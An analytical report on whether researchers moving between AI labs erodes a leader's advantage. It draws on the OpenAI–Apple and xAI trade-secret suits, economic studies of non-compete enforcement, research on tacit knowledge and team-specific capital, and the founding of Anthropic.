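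On 27 November OpenAI countersued, making a similar claim against Apple. It says an Apple employee came to OpenAI for six months, saw the plans for a new device and later products, and then went back to Apple. In October OpenAI had told the court that this person sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026) reports that OpenAI now also says he presented its plans to senior Apple staff, apparently at Apple's request. Apple denies using him to get confidential information, and said in October that its own investigation had found none.

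Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that the trial is due to start on 19 July 2027. By then Liu will have been gone from Apple for about a year and a half. A device design may still be worth protecting at that point. But in the example used earlier, a frontier lab's secrets last about a year, so most would be worthless to their owner before a jury heard about them, and an early court order would matter much more to the lab than a verdict.

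### Do lawsuits deter moves even when they fail?

A lawsuit could discourage people from leaving even if the employer loses it, and OpenAI argues that Apple wants this. It says Apple encourages employees to work on their personal Apple devices and accounts, then makes it hard to separate work files from personal ones when they leave. According to OpenAI, almost anyone who quits therefore still has some of Apple's files. Apple can then accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, says the countersuit quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar complaint about xAI, calling its request for a six-month pause an attempt to "bully" former employees, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

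OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, and its countersuit suggests that a man may have joined it to steal documents. Still, an accusation can seriously harm an employee. Li lost a job offer, had to surrender his devices and faced possible criminal charges. OpenAI needed about nine months to get rid of xAI's suit. A company of its size can manage that, but a small start-up might well prefer a candidate whose last employer was less likely to sue.

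These figures give little evidence that lawsuits deter people from leaving, but they are too rough to rule it out. Apple counted more than 400 of its former employees at OpenAI in July. In November OpenAI said that 400 people had left Apple to join it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Hiring might have slowed after the lawsuit, or both companies might have used a round number. xAI also sued, and The Next Web reported that all 11 of Musk's original co-founders had left by June 2026, but that count doesn't show how many left after the first lawsuit or how many would have left without it.

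A lawsuit probably discourages researchers from copying files more than it discourages them from changing jobs. Someone who takes no files faces little legal risk, and Lin's rulings protect the new employer too. The risk is greatest for someone who has kept files, even by accident, and a recruiter can reduce it by telling candidates to bring nothing from their old employer and to clear their devices properly. If hiring labs respond this way, lawsuits will reduce the number of files that move between companies, but researchers will keep changing jobs.

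Labs still seem to find trade secret suits worthwhile. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are turning to them because engineers are scarce and other kinds of intellectual property protect AI poorly.

### Measures outside court

A lab can also try to prevent leaks through contracts and internal rules. The table shows how each measure affects people, documents and ideas.

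| Measure | Does it stop the person? | Does it stop the document? | Does it stop the idea? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality agreement | No | Often, if the lab can trace copies | On paper, but a breach is hard to prove |
| Non-disparagement term | No | No | No, only criticism of the lab |
| Repayment clause | Makes leaving expensive, but California now bans most new ones | No | No |
| Splitting information among teams | No | Limits what each person can copy | Partly, since each person knows less |
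| Publication embargo | No, and it may drive some people away | Delays the paper | Delays it for outsiders |

Most of these lawsuits are based on confidentiality agreements. Li signed one in February 2024, and its breach was the first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025). An agreement can cover information that might not qualify as a trade secret, so the employer can still sue for breach of contract if its trade-secret claim fails. But if an agreement were so broad that it kept a researcher from working in AI at all, a California court would probably treat it as a disguised non-compete.

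How well an agreement protects a lab's knowledge also depends on how well the lab secures its files. According to PPC Land, xAI's precautions included background checks, security training and encryption on employees' devices. If xAI's account is right, Li still uploaded the whole code base.

Non-disparagement terms forbid employees to criticise the company. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) reports, citing a Washington Post investigation, that many staff at Google DeepMind in London signed one as a condition of employment. Dozens discussed the clause internally, and one employee thought it was meant to intimidate people, whether or not a court would enforce it. Such a clause may keep the public from learning about a lab's problems, but it doesn't stop an engineer from using what they know at a competitor.

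Repayment clauses make it expensive for a worker to leave. In California, Assembly Bill 692 created section 16608, which now bans most new ones, including terms that let an employer start or resume collecting an existing debt because a worker leaves.

For AI labs, the most important exception is for signing bonuses. An employer can ask for part of one back if the worker quits within two years, as long as the repayment shrinks in proportion to the time served and the employer meets other conditions, such as having let the worker choose to receive the money at the end of the period instead. Someone who takes a $10 million bonus on these terms and quits after six months would owe $7.5 million. That is a serious deterrent unless the next employer covers it, which a frontier lab could easily do. Labs can also still pay people more for staying. Nathan and colleagues think the new limits may lead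 to more trade-secret claims, since employers have lost another way to keep staff.

A lab can also split information among teams, which limits what a departing employee can take. Suppose a lab's training method depends on five unpublished techniques and a separate team works on each. An engineer who leaves for a rival knows one technique in detail, so the rival still has to find the other four. The protection fails if the rival hires someone from every team, or the manager who coordinates them. Since departures from AI labs tend to cluster, this could happen quite quickly.

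Internal secrecy also slows the lab down. An engineer will take longer to work out why a training run failed if the cause lies in data that only another team may see. In the earlier example, the leader made 12 innovations a year, the runner-up made 10, and the gap settled at two. Suppose strict internal secrecy doubles the life of a secret to two years but cuts the leader's output to 11. The gap is then one innovation a year multiplied by two years, which is still two, so the lab has slowed its research without extending its lead. Secrecy widens the gap only if it lengthens the life of secrets by a larger factor than it shrinks the leader's advantage in speed.

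DeepMind has also limited what it publishes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive. Nolan relays this report and DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing research. A published method is no longer secret, so an embargo keeps it eligible for trade-secret protection for another six months. The embargo also complements the non-competes DeepMind reportedly uses in London. A researcher who finishes a paper, resigns and waits out a six-month non-compete joins the rival at about the time the paper comes out. In California, the same researcher could join the rival at once and would know that the method works, though they would be forbidden to reveal it.

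The embargo may also have made people more likely to leave. Researchers at Zeki Data, which tracks AI staff, think the tighter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. DeepMind's hiring position worsened over the same period. Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the recent departures, including rivals' cash offers, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. It is hard to say how much the publication rules contributed. But delaying a paper by six months is of little use if its author gets frustrated and joins a competitor before it appears.

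## In other industries, does freer movement spread knowledge and limit concentration?

In other industries, economists have good evidence that freer movement spreads knowledge, but much less evidence that it limits concentration. Most of the evidence comes from American states that made non-competes easier or harder to enforce, because economists can compare them with states whose laws didn't change.

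### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The debate began with a comparison of Silicon Valley and Route 128, a highway around Boston whose companies led the minicomputer industry in the 1970s and early 1980s. By the early 1990s, Silicon Valley had overtaken them. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian attributed much of this to culture. Engineers in Silicon Valley moved often between companies and took tacit knowledge with them, while Boston's companies kept more to themselves.

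In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson attributed that culture to a difference in law, since Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't. He called California's rule "the causal antecedent" of its fast-moving labour market (quoted in Marx, Strumsky and Fleming 2008, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*). But he was more careful than many who later cited him, and allowed that the rule might suit only a particular kind of industry at a particular time.

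The comparison is weak evidence because the regions differed in much more than their law. Personal computers displaced the minicomputers that Boston's companies made. During the minicomputer boom, Boston's engineers had changed jobs and founded spin-offs even though their state enforced non-competes. California's companies could keep employees in other ways, such as trade-secret suits and pay that arrived only after several years. Boston recovered, especially in the life sciences, long before Massachusetts restricted non-competes in 2018.

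Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, checked whether people there change jobs more often. They used monthly data on the 20 largest metropolitan areas from the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey on employment. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. But the economists warned that they had "no direct evidence" that the law was the reason, and that local culture might explain the difference. Their data also couldn't show what the new employers learned.

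They studied job-hopping because, they argue, it moves talent and resources towards the firms with the best innovations. In AI, this could help a promising newcomer, but it could equally strengthen a firm that is already ahead.

### What happens to job moves when the law changes

Michigan banned non-competes from 1905 until 27 March 1985, when a reform of the state's antitrust law repealed the ban, apparently by accident. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis do not mention non-competes, and a local labour lawyer told Marx and colleagues that the change came "out of the blue". Legislators often change a law in response to what is happening in the economy, which makes it hard to tell what the law itself did. Michigan's repeal was apparently not such a response, which makes it close to an experiment.

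Marx and colleagues used patents to track inventors' moves between employers. They compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce non-competes, and accounted for changes in the car industry. Michigan's inventors moved less after the repeal. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) puts the drop at 15.4%.

The drop was steepest for inventors whose skills were specific to their employer and for those who worked in narrow technical fields. A C++ programmer can find work in an unrelated industry, but a speech-recognition scientist is most likely to find it at a rival of the old employer. Specialists in training frontier models are in much the same position as the scientist, so non-competes probably restrict AI researchers more than they restrict most software engineers.

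Hawaii changed its law in the other direction on 1 July 2015, when it banned non-competes in new contracts at software and information-technology businesses but not in other industries. Balasubramanian and colleagues could therefore compare Hawaii's technology workers both with workers in the state's other industries and with technology workers elsewhere. They used unemployment-insurance records from spring 2013 to early 2017.

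Before the ban, about 9% of these technology workers left their employer in a typical quarter. The ban raised that rate by about 11%, or roughly one extra departure each quarter for every 100 workers. Monthly pay rose by 4.2% for new hires but only 0.7% for technology workers as a whole.

These effects faded. The gain in new hires' pay fell from about 5.5% in the first year to 1.7% afterwards, and the rise in departures shrank too. This is surprising, since the ban covered only new contracts and should have freed more people each year. Some of the early movers may have postponed leaving until the ban began. Hawaii is also only one state, and the count of departures includes everyone who left, not just those who joined a rival.

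Balasubramanian and colleagues also followed workers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that didn't enforce non-competes. Because the law changed little over the period, other differences between the states could explain part of this.

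### From job moves to inventions

If people change jobs less often, firms may also invent less, because fewer ideas reach them from outside. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, tested this by scoring how easily employers could enforce non-competes in each state, every year from 1991 to 2014. Most changes in the score came from precedent-setting court decisions. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. An average-sized increase in enforceability cut a state's patents by 16% to 18% on this measure. The loss grew over time and lasted at least ten years.

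Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, found a similar result using different records of the law. They studied 26 changes in non-compete enforcement between 1991 and 2016, 17 stricter and nine looser. They estimate that an average-sized tightening leads companies in the state to file 13% fewer patents after five years and reduces inventors' moves between firms by 22%.

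Ohio is one of the clearest cases. In March 2004 the state's Supreme Court ruled that employers could have existing staff sign non-competes without giving them anything beyond continued employment. Companies could therefore introduce non-competes immediately at almost no cost. Reinmuth and Rockall compared Ohio with a "synthetic" Ohio, a weighted average of states whose law had not changed, and found that the real state's patenting fell behind. Patenting also fell in a category that covers business software. Among inventors in that field, moves between Ohio firms dropped sharply below moves into and out of the state. That fits the change in law, because non-competes usually cover a limited area.

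Two results from Johnson and colleagues suggest that the fall in job moves caused much of the loss. Patenting fell most in the types of technology where inventors' mobility fell most. Stricter enforcement also had twice as large an effect on patents that cited another American firm's work as on patents that didn't. If it had simply made staff less motivated, for example, it is hard to see why inventions that built on another firm's work would be affected so much more.

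Reinmuth and Rockall's *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (2023, revised November 2025) adds that the most novel patents and the most innovative firms suffered the largest losses. Reinmuth and Rockall think a reduced flow of knowledge is the likely cause.

Strong non-competes make it easier for a firm to keep an invention secret instead of patenting it, so patents could fall even if firms invented as much as before. Johnson and colleagues checked this by looking at medicines and medical devices, where firms patent almost every new idea because competitors can take a product apart and copy it. Patenting fell there too. They also found no detectable change in how often firms reported having valuable trade secrets.

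Johnson and colleagues also looked at whole technologies across the country to test whether inventors had merely taken their ideas to other states. If inventors had only moved, the national loss of patents would have been close to zero. The researchers instead estimate that if every state tightened its law by the average amount, a typical technology would lose 23% of its patents. When a single state tightened its law, the loss within that state was 18.4%.

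### What this implies for a lead

These studies measure how much firms invent, while the claim about AI concerns the gap between firms. Stricter non-competes affect that gap by helping the leader keep its secrets for longer, but also by slowing the leader's own research, because it learns less from other firms.

The earlier example of two labs shows how these effects combine. Suppose the law tightens by the average amount, Reinmuth and Rockall's estimates for patents and job moves apply to innovations at the two labs, and secrets leak only when people change jobs. With 22% fewer moves, a secret lasts about 15 months instead of 12.

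| | Leader's innovations per year | Runner-up's innovations per year | Life of a secret | Gap in innovations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 12 | 10 | 12 months | 2.0 |
| Both labs slow by 13% | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.4 months | 2.2 |
| Leader slows by 13%, runner-up by 26% | 10.4 | 7.4 | 15.4 months | 3.9 |

The gap hardly changes if both labs slow by the same proportion, but it almost doubles if the runner-up slows twice as much. A larger slowdown for the runner-up is plausible, because a lab that is behind probably relies more on other people's ideas, and stricter enforcement does the most harm to inventions that draw on other firms' work. But nobody has measured the effect on leaders and followers separately. The arithmetic also covers only an average change in the law, and the difference between California's ban and a typical state's rule is much larger.

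### Firm size and concentration

The most direct evidence on concentration comes from Florida, which made non-competes much easier to enforce in 1996. Judges, for example, could no longer refuse to enforce one on the grounds that it would cause the employee economic hardship. In *Non-competes, business dynamism, and concentration*, Kang and Fleming (2020) compared the number of new workplaces that firms of different sizes opened in Florida metropolitan areas and in areas in other states between 1993 and 1999.

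Firms with fewer than 50 employees opened 5.6% fewer workplaces in Florida than expected from the comparison, while firms with more than 1,000 employees opened 8.5% more. The share of workers employed by these large firms rose by two percentage points, from about 40.6%. An index of business concentration rose by 4.4%.

Kang and Fleming suggest several reasons large firms cope better with non-competes. They can pay a new hire's old employer to release the person, and they can afford lawyers if it refuses. They can also place the new hire in a part of the business that doesn't compete with the old employer, then transfer the person when the non-compete ends. Google or Microsoft could do this with an AI researcher far more easily than a start-up that only builds models.

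Kang and Fleming's results held when they compared Florida's areas with others that had similar industries. When they used only seven areas near the state border, the growth of large firms was still clear, but the fall in small firms' new workplaces almost disappeared. This check is not very precise because it uses so few areas. Kang and Fleming present Florida as a single case and warn that loosening the law may not simply reverse the effects of tightening it.

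Their index also doesn't measure what people fear in AI, because it is built from the share of workers in each size class of firm rather than in each company. Suppose firms with more than 10,000 employees have 40% of the workers in each of two otherwise identical cities. Both cities get the same score, even if five companies share those workers in one and a single company employs them all in the other. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all count as large firms. The Florida study therefore suggests that non-competes favour big companies over small ones, but it can't show whether they help the biggest extend their lead over other large companies.

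A study by Stuart and Sorenson (2003) is closer to the question of what happens after a purchase. They looked at how many new biotech firms people founded after an existing one went public or another company bought it. Marx and colleagues report that these events led to proportionally more new firms in states that did not enforce non-competes. This fits step 5 of the claim, since buying a company didn't stop people from starting new competitors. However, a biotech start-up doesn't need a frontier lab's compute.

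Researchers disagree about how much non-competes discourage new firms in general. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement reduced the number of new businesses and had an especially large effect on patenting by start-ups. Reinmuth and Rockall found no significant change in applications to start a business, and concluded that established firms accounted for most of the lost patents. The data may partly explain the difference, because Reinmuth and Rockall's application figures cover most kinds of prospective business, including many that will never hire an engineer.

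Evidence from Hawaii suggests that a ban's effect depends on which workers it covers. The Economic Innovation Group's *Noncompete Reform Research Note* (2023) found that the number of technology workplaces in Hawaii rose by 10.2% after the state's ban, and that skilled technology workers spread out across more employers. Oregon freed only low-wage workers from non-competes, and the group found no significant change in the number of workplaces there. This supports the idea that new firms form more easily when skilled people can change jobs, though the positive result again comes from a single state.

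### The case for non-competes

Non-competes could also encourage innovation, because an employer may be reluctant to pay for knowledge that employees can take to a rival. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Suppose a lab spends $5 million on training runs that teach an engineer how to fix a common failure. A rival that hires the engineer gets the lesson without paying for the runs, so it can afford to offer a higher salary. The first lab must then match the offer or lose the engineer. If it expects this, it may spend less on such lessons.

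The law professors Barnett and Sichelman made this case in 2020, along with the objections to the Silicon Valley story described above. They argued that the best-known statistical studies at the time had serious flaws and did not show that non-competes reduce innovation. They thought the effect varies between industries, firms and kinds of worker, so judges should keep deciding case by case whether a particular clause is reasonable.

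There is evidence that enforceable non-competes increase investment. Johnson and colleagues found that when non-competes became easier to enforce, publicly traded firms increased their intangible investment, which includes research, but did not change their spending on physical assets. They note that Jeffers (2023), using a slightly different method, found the opposite pattern, with more physical investment and no change in intangible investment. For an AI lab, the first result would suggest more spending on research, and the second more spending on chips and data centres. Jeffers also found that fewer new firms entered when non-competes were easier to enforce.

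Non-competes may also affect what firms work on. Conti (2014) studied changes in enforcement in Texas and Florida and found that stricter enforcement led firms to take on riskier research. Xiao (2022) found almost the reverse among makers of medical devices, where stricter enforcement encouraged inventions that built on existing knowledge and discouraged those that departed from it. Neither result is a reliable guide to AI.

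The strongest reply to the investment argument is that the same publicly traded firms invested more but produced fewer patents. Johnson and colleagues conclude that firms lost more through other effects of non-competes than they gained from the extra investment. They designed their study partly to answer Barnett and Sichelman, and used every change in state law over 24 years instead of a few prominent ones, so the criticism that researchers had drawn broad conclusions from one or two states no longer applies to the best evidence.

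However, this doesn't prove that a complete ban is best. Kang and Fleming point out that none of the states they reviewed switched completely from one regime to the other, and that most changes were matters of degree. Barnett and Sichelman could still be right that some non-competes do more good than harm.

Someone could accept their argument and still believe that job moves limit a lead. If non-competes encourage investment, they do so by helping firms keep what they learn. Allowing non-competes might therefore bring better AI models sooner, but also make it harder for anyone to catch up with the company that built them.

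### How far the results apply to AI labs

Job moves could matter more in AI than the studies suggest, because labs publish or patent little about how they train their best models, which makes patents a poor measure of what they know. A rival can read a patent without hiring anyone. People who change firms also carry knowledge that isn't in patents, which Reinmuth and Rockall say includes unfinished research, methods, and the knowledge of what doesn't work. This makes up a larger share of what a lab knows when the lab keeps its methods secret.

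In many industries, a few engineers with a good idea and modest funding can start a serious competitor, but to compete at the frontier of AI they would also need an enormous number of chips. Freer movement therefore mainly helps labs that already have chips or can raise the money for them. This makes the findings about small firms in Florida and biotech start-ups hard to apply to AI, while those about knowledge passing between established firms apply more easily.

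Evidence from other industries is also harder to apply to AI because there are so few frontier labs. Averaging over many firms and thousands of inventors can reveal a modest effect because chance events mostly cancel out. With only a handful of labs, one team's decision to leave could matter more than a change in the law. And a state's patent count can rise when people move more freely, even if most of the best inventors end up at one company.

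The investment argument is probably weaker for AI than for most industries, at least for now. Labs in California can't use non-competes and still spend billions of dollars on research and compute, though they might spend more if non-competes were allowed. Much of that money buys chips, which a departing employee can't take to a competitor.

Timing may be the biggest difficulty. Reinmuth and Rockall found the largest drop in patents five years after a change in the law, and Johnson and colleagues found that the loss was still growing after that. Job moves can respond much faster, as they did within a year in Hawaii, and AI labs can try a new hire's idea sooner than a drug company or carmaker can. But if knowledge took even two or three years to have its full effect at a rival, a lab whose research was accelerating could get far ahead in that time.

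## How much of a lab's know-how can a person or team carry away?

A researcher who changes labs takes ideas, warnings and judgement, but leaves behind colleagues, tools and chips that helped make them productive. Teams that move together seem to lose less. Most of the evidence is about physicists, stock analysts and inventors, because outsiders can't observe what a new hire tells a frontier lab.

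### A laser nobody could build from the instructions

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they stay upright, and an explanation wouldn't teach anyone else to ride. The sociologist Collins (2001) pointed out that scientists can still pass on tacit knowledge through personal contact.

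Collins's best-known example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970 after keeping it classified for two years. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traces how British laboratories learned to build their own. The equipment was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. But several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, and Collins found nobody who had succeeded. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser. Four of the 12 links through which the technique spread involved a person moving for a long period, and the rest were visits and telephone calls.

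In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins described one reason the articles weren't enough. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and built their own. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

Personal contact can evidently spread mistakes as well as skills. Even the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossible. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

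Scientists also held things back from competitors. Some answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which worked because visitors often didn't know what to ask. Hiring someone from the competing lab gets around this, because the person who knows the answer is there when the problem comes up.

### The equivalents in AI

An exact copy of an AI lab's code, data and settings would usually run, whereas a British group's seemingly exact copy of a working laser failed. Much of what AI researchers remember is therefore valuable to a rival only because they leave the files behind. The rest is valuable because the next model always differs from the last. It may be larger, or use different data or new chips, and the old files alone aren't enough to work out what to do.

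Failed experiments are the simplest case. Many changes that researchers try don't improve a model, and labs rarely publish the failures. Someone could write a list of them on a few pages, so this knowledge is more secret than tacit. It is also easy to use quietly, because a researcher who knows that an idea failed doesn't propose it.

Keeping a large training run stable is more like building the laser. The detail that matters could be a habit, such as how engineers round numbers on a particular chip. An engineer who changes labs may not realise it mattered until a run at the new lab goes wrong.

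Judgement about which research to bet on is the hardest kind of know-how to assess. A lab can afford only a few very large experiments, and people have to choose them based on the results of small ones. If someone has chosen well three times, a new employer can't tell from so few choices whether that person has excellent judgement or was lucky.

### What the hiring firm learns

Management researchers use "learning by hiring" to mean what a firm gains by recruiting another firm's experts. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with the engineers if the hiring firm was less tied to its own past research. It also helped if their expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and if they worked outside its core technology.

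Two of these conditions suggest that frontier labs learn less from one another's staff than newcomers would. A researcher who moves between frontier labs usually has expertise close to the new lab's own and works on its main product. A carmaker starting an AI group would have more to learn from the same person, though it could do much less with what it learned. The remaining condition is more favourable to learning, since frontier labs are fairly young and replace their models often enough to change course. Patents also don't show the benefit of learning which experiments to skip.

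The people who move are not a random sample, either. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of their work was one factor in whether they moved. So what a firm learns from the people it chose to hire is a poor guide to what it would learn from their average colleague.

Knowledge can also flow back to the firm that lost the employee. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of firms that had hired their staff, presumably because former colleagues stay in touch. If the same happens in AI, a leading lab that loses a researcher to a follower may learn more about what the follower is doing, which would offset part of the follower's gain.

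### What stars lose when they move

The best evidence that people leave some of their ability behind when they change jobs comes from Wall Street. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked among the best in their industry, based on scores from the money managers who used their research. Analysts are useful to study because most who changed jobs stayed in the New York area, covered the same industries and served the same clients, so little changed except their employer.

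Groysberg and colleagues found that when star Wall Street analysts changed banks, their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. Yet 85% of the people they interviewed on Wall Street thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days getting information that an assistant there could have found in under an hour. They also cite research on 2,086 mutual fund managers, which attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution.

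The size of the loss depended on where the analysts went and whether they went alone. The table gives the results from *Can They Take It With Them?*, a fuller analysis.

| Type of move | What happened to the star's performance |
| --- | --- |
| To a bank with weaker capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| Between banks with similar capabilities | A decline that lasted two years |
| To a bank with better capabilities | No significant decline |
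| Alone | Among the largest declines |
| With other members of the team | No significant decline |

This counts against the claim that job moves erode a lead. A researcher who leaves the leading lab for a follower is like an analyst who moves to a weaker bank, while one who moves in the other direction loses little. If compute matters to researchers as much as a bank's data systems and sales staff mattered to analysts, the leader will gain more from the people it hires than its rivals will gain from the people it loses.

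The comparison with analysts has limits. Money managers may have scored an analyst lower partly because a smaller bank was less visible, and Groysberg and colleagues warned against generalising too far from one profession. They also measured the stars' own performance and not what their new colleagues learned from them, so their results don't rule out that a researcher whose output falls by a fifth can still keep 50 colleagues from pursuing an approach that won't work.

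### The value of a team

Working partnerships usually end for reasons connected with the work, which makes it hard to measure their value. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, solved this problem by studying partnerships in which an inventor had died. They matched each of 4,714 US inventors who died at 60 or younger with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared the two groups' co-inventors.

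Eight years after a co-inventor died, the surviving inventors were earning 4% less than those who hadn't lost one. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The effect was specific to people who had invented things with the person who died, so general disruption at the firm didn't explain it. It was largest where the two had worked together closely, and it mainly affected the kind of work they had done jointly.

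Jaravel and colleagues also found that the value of a partnership seems to come from people learning over several projects how to work with each other, rather than from suiting each other from the start. They call this value "team-specific capital" because it is useful only within that team.

When a researcher resigns alone, the old lab's remaining staff become less productive, but the new lab doesn't gain what they lost, because that capital was specific to the team. Unlike after a death, the former partners may work together again.

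Bankruptcies show what happens when many inventors have to move at once. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But people who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. This may partly be because the best teams were the most likely to stay together.

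### Spillovers through AI workers

Two recent studies look at AI workers specifically. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace where 3,502 listed American companies got their AI staff. They scored each company by the share of staff working on AI at the firms it hired from, averaged across its AI hires. For example, a company that hired three AI workers from a firm where 10% of the staff work on AI and one from a firm where 2% do would score 8%.

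Companies with higher scores had higher sales, after allowing for their own staff, capital and materials. The effect was small, as doubling the score was associated with an estimated 0.35% more sales. Earlier studies of ordinary IT workers found effects four to six times larger, but there are about ten times as many IT workers as AI workers. After allowing for this, Wang and colleagues conclude that spillovers from AI workers are two to three times as large as those from IT workers.

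They also found that companies benefited mainly from hiring people from firms with few layers of management or firms that experimented a lot. AI staff from these firms tended to have broader jobs. If generalists carry more knowledge, labs have another reason to split their secrets among teams.

The result about flat firms is doubtful, though, because the researchers measured flatness by dividing a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, which they capped at 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels would score 10,000, while a start-up with 100 employees and four levels would score 25. Big companies therefore look flat, and the finding may mostly show that it helps to hire from them.

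*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mapped AI workers' moves between firms. Firms one standard deviation more central in this network had enterprise values about 2.3% higher the next year, after accounting for workforce size. New hires may have brought useful knowledge, or investors may have valued firms that AI specialists wanted to join.

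Neither result applies closely to frontier labs. The data cover many retailers, banks and manufacturers, which mostly use AI rather than train the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout both periods, so Wang and colleagues could not include them in their sales data.

### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic is the clearest case of a team leaving one AI lab to build another. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure behind OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*. His teams there also developed scaling laws. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* explains that these laws relate a model's performance to its training data, compute and number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

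Amodei and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI in late 2020 over concerns about safety and, To Vima adds, personal grievances. Anthropic registered in California on 3 February 2021. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, its staff included Tom Brown, the lead engineer on GPT-3, and all but one of its publicly listed employees had worked at OpenAI. A job advertisement described the company as "a single cohesive team" working on a few large projects.

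By December 2021 the new company, Anthropic, had trained a series of language models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported experiments on seven of them, the largest with 52 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. At least ten of the paper's 22 authors had come from OpenAI. If California had enforced twelve-month non-competes, most of these former OpenAI employees could not have joined Anthropic until about the time the paper came out.

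The case shows that a team with enough money can leave a lab's code, models and chips behind and be training large models again within a year. It doesn't show how much of that speed came from what the founders remembered. OpenAI had published papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, so anyone could read the basic method. The founders were also very able and had $124 million to spend, so they might have done nearly as well without having worked at OpenAI.

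Separating these explanations would require a comparison with an equally talented and well-funded group that had no one from OpenAI. Measuring the value of moving as a team would require knowing what the same founders would have achieved at separate companies. Anthropic also gets attention because it succeeded, and other teams may have left a lab and achieved little.

The founders' departure from OpenAI gave a second company the ability to train large models, and OpenAI kept that ability too. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes how the growing AI safety movement supplied new staff to both companies. Scaling laws and training on human feedback had begun at OpenAI as safety projects and later helped make it commercially successful.

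### How fast know-how goes stale

Know-how stops giving a lab an advantage when rivals work it out for themselves or the field no longer needs it. Independent discovery can be quick. Collins reports that a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced TEA laser, though apparently neither had thought of the simpler one.

Scaling laws show how knowledge can become outdated. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the standard advice was to spend most of any extra compute on making the model bigger. Anthropic trained its 52-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is fewer than eight per parameter. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that the same compute would produce a better model if the model were smaller and trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. That was about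 15 months after the founders left. The old advice was now outdated, but the method behind that advice, training several small models to plan a large one, remained useful.

Nobody seems to have measured how fast AI know-how in general becomes outdated, so the one-year life of a secret in the earlier examples is an assumption. To see how much the lifetimes of secrets could differ, suppose a researcher spends three years testing changes to the training method at a leading San Francisco lab, then joins a rival there the day after resigning.

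| What the researcher knows | When the rival can use it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which kinds of experiment tend to fail | At once | The rival can use its chips for something else |
| How to recognise a training run that won't recover | At once | Many of the warning signs are similar on other large models |
| How to get good results from the old lab's testing software | After rebuilding the software | The code stays at the old lab |
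| A technique that helps only in very large runs | When it has enough chips | Small runs don't benefit |
| The exact settings of the model now in training | For a few months | The next model will need different settings |
| What the old lab will release next | Until the release | Everyone can then see it |

The last two are probably the clearest trade secrets in the table, while a general sense of what tends to fail is easier to defend as experience.

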